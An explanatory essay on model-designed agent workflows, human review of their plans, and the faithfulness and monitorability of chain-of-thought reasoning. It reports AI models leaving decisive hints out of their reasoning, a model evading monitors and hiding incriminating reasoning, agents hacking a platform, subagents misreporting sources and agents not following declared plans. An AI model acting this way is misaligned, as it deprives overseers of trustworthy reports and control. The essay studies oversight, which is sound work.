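A design is more useful if it also works on tasks it wasn't made for. Hu and colleagues took three designs from their search on maths problems and ran them unchanged on other tests with GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the best of the three scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best human design. On reading, the best of the three scored 71.9, compared with 64.4 for a vote and 79.4 for a workflow designed for reading, so it had about half of the reading workflow's advantage over the vote. The three designs showed no clear gain on MMLU.

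The designs also carried over to stronger models, though not reliably. One design for the ARC grid puzzles scored 12.7% with GPT-3.5, 37.0% with GPT-4 and 48.3% with a Claude Sonnet model from 2024. The best human designs scored 8.0%, 23.0% and 39.3%. But the design that did best with GPT-3.5 scored 38.7% with Claude Sonnet, slightly below the best human design.

AFlow's advantage shrank on stronger models. On a set of programming problems, one of its workflows beat a vote by 3.1 points with GPT-4o mini, but by only 1.5 points, or about two problems, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models already solved about 94% of the problems, which left little room for improvement.

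On hard maths, the pattern was reversed. GPT-4o solved less than 5% of the problems in the retest with any method, and no workflow helped. GPT-5 solved about a third with a vote, and most of the automatic methods improved on that. A workflow may therefore help most when a model can solve a problem sometimes but not usually, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams gain less when a single agent already does well. If so, workflows will remain useful as models improve, but the tasks that need them will keep changing. The software tests are a reason for caution, because GPT-5 was in the middle range there and every workflow did worse than the vote.

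The newest models in the retest, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Leading models have since improved a lot at designing workflows and carrying out the steps, so these results may understate how well current models do, both with workflows they design and when one model works alone.

### Tasks too large for one context window

Defenders of workflows can reply that most of these tests use short questions, and a multiple-choice question that fits on one page doesn't require a team of agents. A workflow should be more useful when there is too much material for a single agent to handle.

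Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a team write from that material. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an ideal reader should prefer the full material. Real models are not ideal readers. If a long or cluttered context causes a model to miss what matters, a good summary may serve it better than the original.

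Their experiments support the argument against teams on short questions. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that need several facts, and two of the teams had a planner divide the question. The single agent and each team got the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every token budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

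Jwalapuram and colleagues tried to build a test that would suit workflows. Each problem gives a month of share prices and a list of trades by several investors, and asks which investor could have reached a profit target first. Each investor's trades can be checked separately, so the work is easy to divide. GPT-5 scored 57.0% using a vote among five answers. The best automatic method scored 6 points higher at nearly twice the cost, while MAS-Zero scored 33.8% and cost over $9,000.

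A workflow that the researchers designed themselves scored 96.5% and cost $555, compared with $478 for the vote. In this workflow, GPT-5 identifies the investors and the target, separate agents look up the prices and do the calculations for each investor, and ordinary code compares the dates. The automatic methods therefore failed to find a very good way to divide the work. The researchers had an advantage because they had written the problems and knew exactly which steps each one needed. Some of the gain probably also came from using code for the final comparison.

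The problems in this test average about 4,300 tokens, less than half a percent of Claude Fable 5.1's context window, so even this test doesn't address the defenders' main point. The evidence on much larger tasks comes mainly from systems like Anthropic's research tool, whose gain in accuracy may come partly from using several times as many tokens.

Voting across several attempts would be a poor baseline for such tasks, because an agent that can't get through the material in one attempt won't do better with five. A fairer baseline would be a single agent with the same total budget that saves notes and clears its context as it works. None of these studies compares that agent with a model-designed workflow on a task too large for one context window.

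## What can a person read and change in a workflow a model wrote?

Claude Code can write a program that divides a job too large for one context window among subagents. Anthropic released this feature as dynamic workflows in May 2026. Drexler hoped that models would propose structures that people could read well enough to find the mistakes. In a dynamic workflow, the structure is a text file that the user can open and edit.

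Anthropic's user documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, describes a dynamic workflow as a JavaScript script that Claude writes and a separate program runs in the background. With ordinary subagents, Claude decides what to do next after each result, and every result goes into its context window. In a dynamic workflow, the script determines the next step and stores intermediate results in variables. Only the final answer enters Claude's context, so a run can involve hundreds of agents without filling it.

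The script can't read files or run commands itself. It coordinates agents that do, mainly with three instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `agent()` | Starts one subagent with a given prompt |
| `pipeline()` | Goes through a list and starts a subagent for each item |
| `parallel()` | Starts several agent tasks at once and waits for all of them to finish |

### Three failures that workflows should prevent

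Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes three failures that become more likely the longer Claude works on a complex task in one context window. Claude may declare the job done too early, for example after dealing with 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own results when judging them. It can also drift from the original goal, because software summarises a long conversation to save space, and each summary may lose a detail such as "don't do X".

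A script can counter all three. A loop in code goes through every item on a list, however long. A separate agent can judge each result. Each subagent also starts with a fresh context window and a narrow goal, so it has less time to drift. The engineers give no figures for how much workflows reduce these failures. A script can also lose a detail, for example if Claude leaves "don't do X" out of the subagents' prompts, but a person can find that omission by reading the script before the run.

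### Checking 60 claims

Suppose a charity is about to publish a report that contains 60 factual claims, and it wants Claude to check them all. The engineers suggest having one agent identify the claims and a separate subagent check each one. Leaving out the header and the definition of `claimList`, which requires the first answer to be a list, the script could look like this:

```javascript
phase('List claims')
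const list = await agent('List every factual claim in report.md.',
  { schema: claimList })

phase('Check claims')
const checks = await pipeline(list.claims, claim =>
  agent('Check this claim against a reliable source: ' + claim))

return checks.filter(Boolean)
```

A person can find faults by reading this script. Each checker receives one claim without the surrounding text, so a checker that gets "donations rose 12% that year" can't tell which year to look up. A careful reader would notice this and tell the first agent to include details such as the year in each claim.

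But suppose the first agent lists only 50 of the 60 claims. A person reading the script would see no error, because the instruction to list every claim is correct. Claude Code checks that the answer is a list, so a list of 50 claims passes. Fifty subagents then check their claims correctly, and the charity gets 50 verdicts with no sign that ten claims are missing. The loop guarantees a checker for every claim on the list, but the single agent that writes the list can still stop early.

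A count would reveal the fault. Claude Code shows how many agents are working in each phase, so someone who knew that the report had 60 claims would notice that there were only 50 checkers. If nobody knows the number, the charity could count the claims on one page and compare them with the list. It could also have a second agent list the claims without seeing the first list. Say the second agent finds 48 claims, of which 40 are also on the first list. It has found 80% of the first agent's claims, so if the two agents miss claims independently, its 48 claims should be about 80% of the total:

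50 × 48 ÷ 40 = 60

Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. Together, the two lists contain 50 + 48 − 40 = 58 different claims, so about two are left to find. The estimate will be too low if both agents tend to skip the same claims, such as those in tables. If both list the same 50, the estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 50 = 50, even if they missed others.

Claims can also disappear at the end of the run. When a subagent hits an error it can't recover from, its result is empty, and `filter(Boolean)` removes empty results. If three of the 50 checkers failed, the charity would receive 47 verdicts. A programmer could spot this in the script, but many users couldn't. The sample script in Anthropic's documentation ends with the same instruction. Claude Code's built-in research workflow is better because it lists any claim it couldn't check as unverified.

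### Where a person can step in

Before a run starts, Claude Code can show the user a list of the planned phases. The user can then approve the run, cancel it, add a comment or open the raw script. In this example the phases are "List claims" and "Check claims", and the list would be the same whether the first agent went on to find 50 claims or 60. The list also doesn't show the problem with the missing context, so the user would have to open the script to find it.

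During the run, a progress view shows the phases and their agents. The user can open any agent to see its prompt, recent tool calls and result, so the charity could read the list of claims while the checkers were still working. It could also pause or stop the run, or restart a single agent. But a script can't wait for a person's answer during a run, except for permission requests. Anthropic advises people who want to sign off between stages to run each stage as a separate workflow. The charity could then approve the list of claims before paying for any checks.

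Claude Code saves each run's script to a file. The user can edit the script, or ask Claude to edit it, and then run it again. Claude Code goes through the agents in the order they started and reuses their saved results until it reaches one that failed or whose prompt has changed. It runs that agent and all later ones again.

This affects how many agents have to run to make a repair. Suppose the charity noticed the ten missing claims after all 51 agents had finished. If it rewrote the first prompt and the new list was complete, 61 agents would have to run. If it instead added steps to the end of the script, the first 51 agents would return their saved results, and only 11 new agents would run, one to find the missing claims and ten to check them.

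### When the approval prompt does not appear

A user's permission mode determines how often Claude Code asks for approval and whether the user sees the list of phases before a run.

| How the user runs Claude Code | When the approval prompt appears |
|---|---|
| Manual mode, or with file edits approved in advance | Every run, unless the user has turned it off for a saved or built-in workflow |
| Auto mode | First launch only |
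| Auto mode with the "ultracode" setting | Never |
| With permission checks bypassed | Never |
| From another program, or without an interactive session | Never, though other permission rules still apply |

In auto mode, a classifier reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. With ultracode on, Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task without being asked.

In manual mode, a user can't turn off the approval prompt for a script that Claude has just written for the current task. This is sensible because nobody has seen the script before. In auto mode, approving one workflow also approves later ones, including scripts that Claude hasn't written yet.

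Most subscribers now start in auto mode. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, reported that it would become the default for Pro, Max and Team users on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* also recommends auto mode for running workflows. Subscribers who follow this advice see the list of phases once. After that, they can still open the scripts and the progress view, but they have to remember to do so.

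### The older argument for visible steps

Even a short script can produce more work than anyone can read. Anthropic describes how the programmer Jarred Sumner used dynamic workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The translation took eleven days and produced about 750,000 lines of code. Hundreds of agents wrote files in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. The main evidence that the translation worked was that 99.8% of Bun's existing tests passed.

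Those tests measure the outcome, and Bun already had thousands of lines of behaviour to compare against. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, the research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, argues that for many important tasks people should supervise the process instead. Developers should divide work into steps people understand and check that each step does its part. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although they had not watched similar telescopes succeed.

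Ought gave two reasons. The outcomes of some decisions, such as a policy's effects over several decades, arrive too late to learn from. And a capable enough system trained to score well on some measure of success may find ways to raise its score without doing what people wanted. Almost a year before Drexler's essay on roles, Ought pointed out that a system could divide up tasks itself, since "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all."

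Ought also expected pressure in the other direction. Developers can start with meaningful steps and then train the whole system on its final results, which usually improves the scores, but the steps may no longer match their names. Moonshot and Sakana AI later trained their orchestrators mainly on whether the final answer was right, which is partly what Ought feared. But they kept most of the worker models fixed, so the training changed how the orchestrators divided the work more than how the workers did it.

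During training, people can also give feedback on each step a model writes. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that in mathematics this produced a much more reliable reward model, which scores another model's attempts. OpenAI did not know how far the result would extend to other subjects.

### Finding the faulty step

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) applied Ought's approach to questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple division of the task and runs it on papers with known answers. For each wrong answer, the developer opens a record of every model call, finds the step that failed, repairs it and runs the test again.

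One task was to determine whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The first version picked the most relevant paragraph of the paper and answered from that. In 71% of the 48 cases, it was right about whether there was a placebo. In the other 14, the trial had used a placebo, but the selection step had missed the passage that stated this most clearly.

The developers changed the workflow to check every paragraph and combine the answers, and accuracy rose to 98%. They had also added a second method that examined each group of patients in the trial. The records showed that this method contributed almost nothing, which the final score could not have shown. Accuracy in describing the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 cases.

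Accuracy also rose on two other tasks, from 53% to 70% on how well participants had kept to their treatment and from 38% to 69% on QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing research. In the treatment task, 80% of the original errors were false claims that the paper didn't contain the information. The selection step caused all 51.

This is good evidence that visible steps help people repair a workflow, but the final workflow wasn't always worth the effort. In 94% of cases, a simple keyword search identified whether there was a placebo, although it described only 10% of placebos correctly.

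The developers also knew the correct answers, had built the system, and had time to study its records, which most users can't say. The charity could know some of the answers in advance by adding a few false claims to a copy of its report. If one of these claims gets no verdict, the list of claims is incomplete, and if one is judged true, the checking is faulty.

### Whether people catch flawed plans

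People who approve a plan before a run have even less information, because there are no results yet. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging money, booking a flight and setting an alarm. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 and wrote a plan for each task before acting. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither.

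Between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit the plans trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct result. This wasn't always a mistake, since the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still led to the correct result 78% of the time when the agent worked without help.

The currency task is a clearer test. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained. The plan always failed when participants couldn't edit it, yet 80% to 89% of them trusted it. Of the people who could edit it, only 10% to 13% ended up with the right transactions.

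Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but their changes often made good plans worse. On a five-point scale, the three good plans scored 5 before editing and an average of 4.3 to 4.8 afterwards. In the alarm task, 89% to 95% of results were correct when people couldn't edit the plan, compared with 75% to 82% when they could.

On a task involving a trip to Japan, the agent's plan was good, but it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 3% to 6% of the time when people couldn't correct it during the run and 22% to 23% of the time when they could.

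Participants earned only five pence extra for each good plan or correct result, and people might check a plan more carefully if it involved spending their own money. GPT-3.5 is also very old now, and newer models write far fewer flawed plans. The remaining flaws may be harder to see, though, because a fluent plan with one missing step looks much like a complete one.

### Reviewing what an agent has done

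*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent from Microsoft that lets people edit its plan, take over the browser and approve risky actions. Twelve people tried it on three set tasks. They often edited the plans, but usually to add their own preferences rather than fix mistakes. Some let problems pass. One person noticed that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website and trusted the result anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and called that "probably good enough".

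In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues scored the results of what appear to be the same sessions. The aquarium task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate but still didn't get the right answer. Reviewing the plan beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it arose only when the agent reached the website.

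A reviewer who knows something the agent doesn't can help a lot. *Magentic-UI* also reports a test on 162 questions in which a language model played the user. When this simulated user had a human-written plan for each question, the success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The researchers regard this as a lower bound on the value of human help, because real users can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks. In 18% of the questions, though, the simulated user had to supply the final answer.

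Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Twelve people looked at the summaries, with the full record also available, and decided whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
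| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants' explanations also suggest a weakness in the flowchart, since people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

Someone who approves a workflow from its list of phases can't tell whether each phase will be done completely. Listing the claims and then checking them is a reasonable process, but if the list leaves out ten of the 60 claims, those ten won't be checked. A requirement such as "the list contains all 60 claims" gives the reviewer something to test.

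Checklists can also make people more confident in wrong answers. The researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface, linked them to the record of the run, and tested it with 12 other people on answers from a GPT-5 agent. People who spotted a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much in a study this small. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it.

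The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so an unmet requirement still got a tick if the agent reported meeting it. In the charity's case, "all claims listed" could get a tick because the first agent reported that it had finished.

### Approval by habit

People may also stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

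A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a website for developers, reports that human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic released its figures to justify showing users fewer prompts, so it had an interest in the result, but people getting tired of the prompts would explain the decline within a session.

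Users seem to pay more attention to plans. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve plans purely by habit. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many flawed plans they catch, because a user may reject a sound plan that isn't what they had in mind. Similarly, the Magentic-UI participants mostly edited plans to suit their preferences.

If people pay less attention with each approval request, developers should save these requests for moments when a person can find a mistake. The charity would probably benefit more from pausing once to compare the list of 50 claims with its report than from approving 50 requests to open a web page.

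## Do the written plan and reasoning show what the system really does?

Suppose the charity reads one checker's reasoning to see how it reached a verdict. The claim is that donations rose 12% in 2024, and someone has added to the prompt, "I think this one is right, but please check." The checker writes that income went up that year, that a new campaign explains the increase, and that the claim is therefore true. This reasoning is legible, meaning that anyone can follow it. But if the same checker calls the claim false when the prompt doesn't include the remark, then the remark decided the verdict, even though it is missing from the explanation.

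Written reasoning is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't yet fully read a model's internal calculations, so they test faithfulness by changing the prompt or the written steps and checking whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested for hidden influences by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In one version, the user suggested an answer; in another, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) summarises the main finding: models wrote reasoning to justify biased answers, including ones biased against demographic groups, without mentioning the bias.

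Later studies count how often a reasoning model mentions a hint that influenced its answer. If a hint influences 40 answers and the model mentions it in 30 of them, the score is 75%. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported a score of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for the same model. That study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of a mention, and the developer may have updated the model between the two studies.

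The gap is so large that neither figure is much use as a general rate for DeepSeek-R1. Even at the higher figure, the reasoning left out a real influence in about a quarter of the affected answers. This kind of test covers only the influences that researchers think to plant.

### Changing the steps

Researchers can also change the reasoning and keep the question the same. In the cafeteria problem, they could change the first result from 3 to 4 and let the model add the 6 new apples. If it answers 10, it used the step. If it still answers 9, it may have not used the step or may have corrected the mistake, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one.

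In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested models by adding mistakes to their written reasoning, cutting it short, rewording it, or replacing it with dots. The researchers' summary, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, reports that models relied heavily on their written steps in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others. Larger models were less faithful on most of the tasks, perhaps because they could more often find the answer without the steps. These models are now very old.

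Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful. Each needs its own test.

| What is wrong with the reasoning | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then justifies it | Plant a hint | The answer changes but the text doesn't mention the hint |
| Writing helps the model calculate, but the words don't describe the calculation | Cut or alter steps | The answer stays the same |
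| The exact wording carries a hidden code | Reword the text | Accuracy drops |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish scores for all three. As of October 2026, none of the three leading developers published all three scores.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

If a hint in the prompt can distort a model's reasoning, one remedy is to keep the hint away from the part of the system that does the reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this by dividing questions into subquestions.

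One of their questions asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons in its own way and then answers. With their main method, factored decomposition, it goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the question and lists subquestions, such as when each band formed.
2. Software sends each subquestion to a fresh context window, which doesn't contain the original question. The answers come back as 1996 and 2004.
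3. The model reads the answers and revises its list. It can put an answer into a later subquestion that depends on it.
4. When the model has what it needs, it sees the original question again with all the subquestions and answers, and gives a final answer.

If the user had added "I think the answer is no", the copies of the model that looked up the dates would not have seen it. The researchers also tested a middle option, in which the model wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context window.

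The experiments used one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and 1,200 questions from four sets. The sets covered multi-step facts, questions that need a strategy, elementary science and common misconceptions.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
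| Dependence on the full reasoning (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer was "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Separate contexts did best on every measure of faithfulness, though the differences in the last row are small and the researchers attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise. Writing subquestions alone made the model depend much more on its steps when someone planted a mistake in them. But the user's suggestion did even more damage with subquestions than with an ordinary chain of thought, and only separate contexts reduced that damage.

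The method lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but had to answer without reasoning, and chain of thought added 6.3 points to that. Using separate contexts kept only a third of this gain. One problem was that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, like the charity's claim about "that year", and then repeated them instead of fixing them.

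However, the comparison changes when the prompt is misleading. With a wrong suggestion from the user, accuracy falls to 86.0 − 21.3 = 64.7% for a chain of thought and 81.8 − 9.2 = 72.6% for separate contexts. If a share x of prompts contained such a suggestion, the two methods would be equally accurate when

4.2 × (1 − x) = 7.9x

which gives x ≈ 0.35. So separate contexts would be the more accurate choice if more than about a third of the prompts were misleading in this way. Few users suggest wrong answers that often, but an agent that reads web pages may see a lot of text that points it to a particular conclusion.

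It is less clear that the reasoning became more faithful in the ordinary sense. Separate contexts made the suggestion less influential, but the researchers never saw the model mention a planted bias with any method. The model also saw the suggestion again in the last step, when it was given the original question, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points.

A model that relies on its written reasoning steps gives a reader a better chance of finding the cause of a wrong answer, but it is also more likely to give a wrong answer when a step is wrong.

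Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that they tested only one model on four sets of questions, and that training a model to decompose questions might reduce the loss of accuracy. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly on current models. The closest later result is from *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which had DeepSeek-V3.2 classify 100 short texts as positive or negative. Asking the model to break down the signs of sentiment one by one raised a measure of how necessary its steps were from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Asking it to explain why each step mattered produced more steps but hardly changed how necessary they were.

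That experiment kept everything in one context, so it doesn't test the most useful part of the older method. It suggests that a prompt can still make a model rely more on its steps while lowering its accuracy, though here the added reliance wasn't worth the lost accuracy.

### Reading reasoning as a safety measure

Faithfulness matters for safety because a monitor, usually another model, may be able to read an agent's reasoning and stop a harmful action. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique opportunity. They accept that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. After OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

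Korbak and colleagues also call the opportunity fragile because developers' decisions could destroy it. For example, Davies and Bearman explain that if training penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may stop writing about them but still act on them. Developers could also adopt models that reason through internal numbers instead of text, which might be faster and more capable.

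A monitor can catch an agent that invents a source even if the agent's reasoning isn't perfectly faithful, as long as the monitor has enough evidence of the invention. *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, therefore measures how well a monitor can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses their tests on another developer's model, describes two kinds of test. In process tests, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as the intermediate results it used to prove a theorem. In intervention tests, researchers change the prompt in a way that alters the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to detect a property of that behaviour, such as whether the model is making up an answer.

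For intervention tests, the Beam team collected 30 responses to each prompt with the change and 30 without it. They used one set of responses to find the questions where the change had a real effect and a new set to score the monitor. Reusing the first set would have favoured questions where the effect looked large by chance.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula for the score:

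score = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases not flagged

A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and passes 80% of good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

### Signs of decline in 2026

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was significantly harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to.

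The same overview describes Astra as better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra could also receive fewer flags if the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. If each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often.

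Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests, so reduced visibility is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. OpenAI cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

The evidence from other developers is more mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, but still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in more powerful models. The developers use different tests, so we can't use these results to rank their models.

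In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers expect the decline to continue. They found that base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's design also let it do more unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong writer draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better are also better at unwritten reasoning.

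Written steps are most useful to a monitor when the model can't do the task without them, and there are fewer such tasks as models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute sees a similar trend in its tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

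Most users see less of a model's reasoning than these researchers do. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI showed summaries of its models' reasoning, not the original text, and that Anthropic could return full or summarised reasoning but left it out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. A user who reads a summary has to trust both that the summary matches the reasoning and that the reasoning matches the model's calculation.

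### Whether agents follow the plan

An agent's actions are easier to check than its reasoning, because software can record every tool call. A researcher can compare this record with the plan to see which steps the agent carried out.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, did this for 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix faults in software. The standard plan came from people and had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, edit the code and test the change. The researchers scored each run with

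compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases the agent carried out, order is the share carried out in the right sequence, and fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, edits it and stops has completed two of the four phases, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

Models differed in what they ignored. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault, especially on easy problems. Devstral-small followed the standard order closely but added phases of its own. When the researchers told it to edit the code before reproducing the fault, it often reproduced the fault first. It seems to have learned a way of working during training that overrode the instruction.

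Some of these departures were sensible, since an agent may not need to reproduce an obvious fault. But all four models fixed more faults with the standard plan, and still more when the plan was repeated every five steps. This suggests that agents also drift from a plan as their context fills with other text.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow plans they have written themselves. Each agent chose a planning approach, wrote a plan, and then did the task one action at a time with the plan in its context. A program counted the plan as kept if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between. The table gives the range of results for three open models.

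| Type of task | Runs that kept to the plan |
|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulation | 22–27% |
| Web tasks in Mind2Web | 28–45% |
| Fixing software | 12–25% |
| Web tasks in WebArena | 42–68% |

Agents were much less likely to follow longer plans. On the household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none with more than seven.

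These figures are rough. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program's judgments matched each person's about as well. The test is also strict, since a single missed step counts as a failure. Larger models might do better. Still, someone who approved one of the longer plans would have been wrong to assume the agent would carry it out as written.

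Oota and colleagues then had software enforce the structure, for example by assigning the subgoals in order. With DeepSeek-V4, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 84% when software divided each task into subgoals for separate workers. It reached 92% when software ran several plans and a judge picked the best result, though this took more computation. On software faults, subgoals raised success from 36% to 44%. Enforcing a plan can therefore improve the result and make the plan a better guide to what the system does.

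Enforcement didn't guarantee that the agents finished. With subgoals, they completed the whole plan within their budget in only 30–41% of household tasks. Claude Code's dynamic workflows have a similar limit, because each subagent still decides how to do its own part.

A good-looking plan may also be a poor guide to how well the agent will do. In the household tests, a model rated each plan from 0 to 3, and the correlation between this rating and success was never above 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 when it succeeded 48% of the time and 2.53 when it succeeded 91% of the time. Most plans scored near the top of the scale, which makes a strong correlation less likely, but a reviewer who sees only good-looking plans has the same difficulty telling which ones will succeed.

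### What subagents report back

The record of tool calls can be long, so an orchestrator usually reads only each subagent's summary. Suppose one of the charity's checkers tries to open the official accounts, gets an error, finds the figure in a blog post and returns "Confirmed". The verdict may be right, but the summary omits that the checker never saw a reliable source. If the orchestrator then writes "All claims checked against reliable sources", that statement is false.

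There seems to be little direct research on how often this happens. The hint tests give some reason for concern because they show that a model can leave out what decided its answer. But they test explanations of reasoning, and a summary of actions is easier to verify. The charity can open the checker and see which pages it read. The charity could also require every verdict to include the source's address and a short quotation, then have ordinary software confirm that the quotation appears on the page.

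Subagents' original reasoning can also be hard to read. Davies and Bearman mention that a recent OpenAI report on misaligned agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from the subagents' chains of thought. Readers of that report could at least compare the two versions, while an orchestrator's user often sees only the final version.

### Drexler's answer to hidden meanings

A reader of Drexler's essay on roles objected that models exchanging messages in human language would start to encode things that people couldn't see, and that more training would make this worse. Drexler agreed that using human language doesn't guarantee that people can understand the messages. He thought other AI systems might be able to explain them, but that it would be unwise to rely on this.

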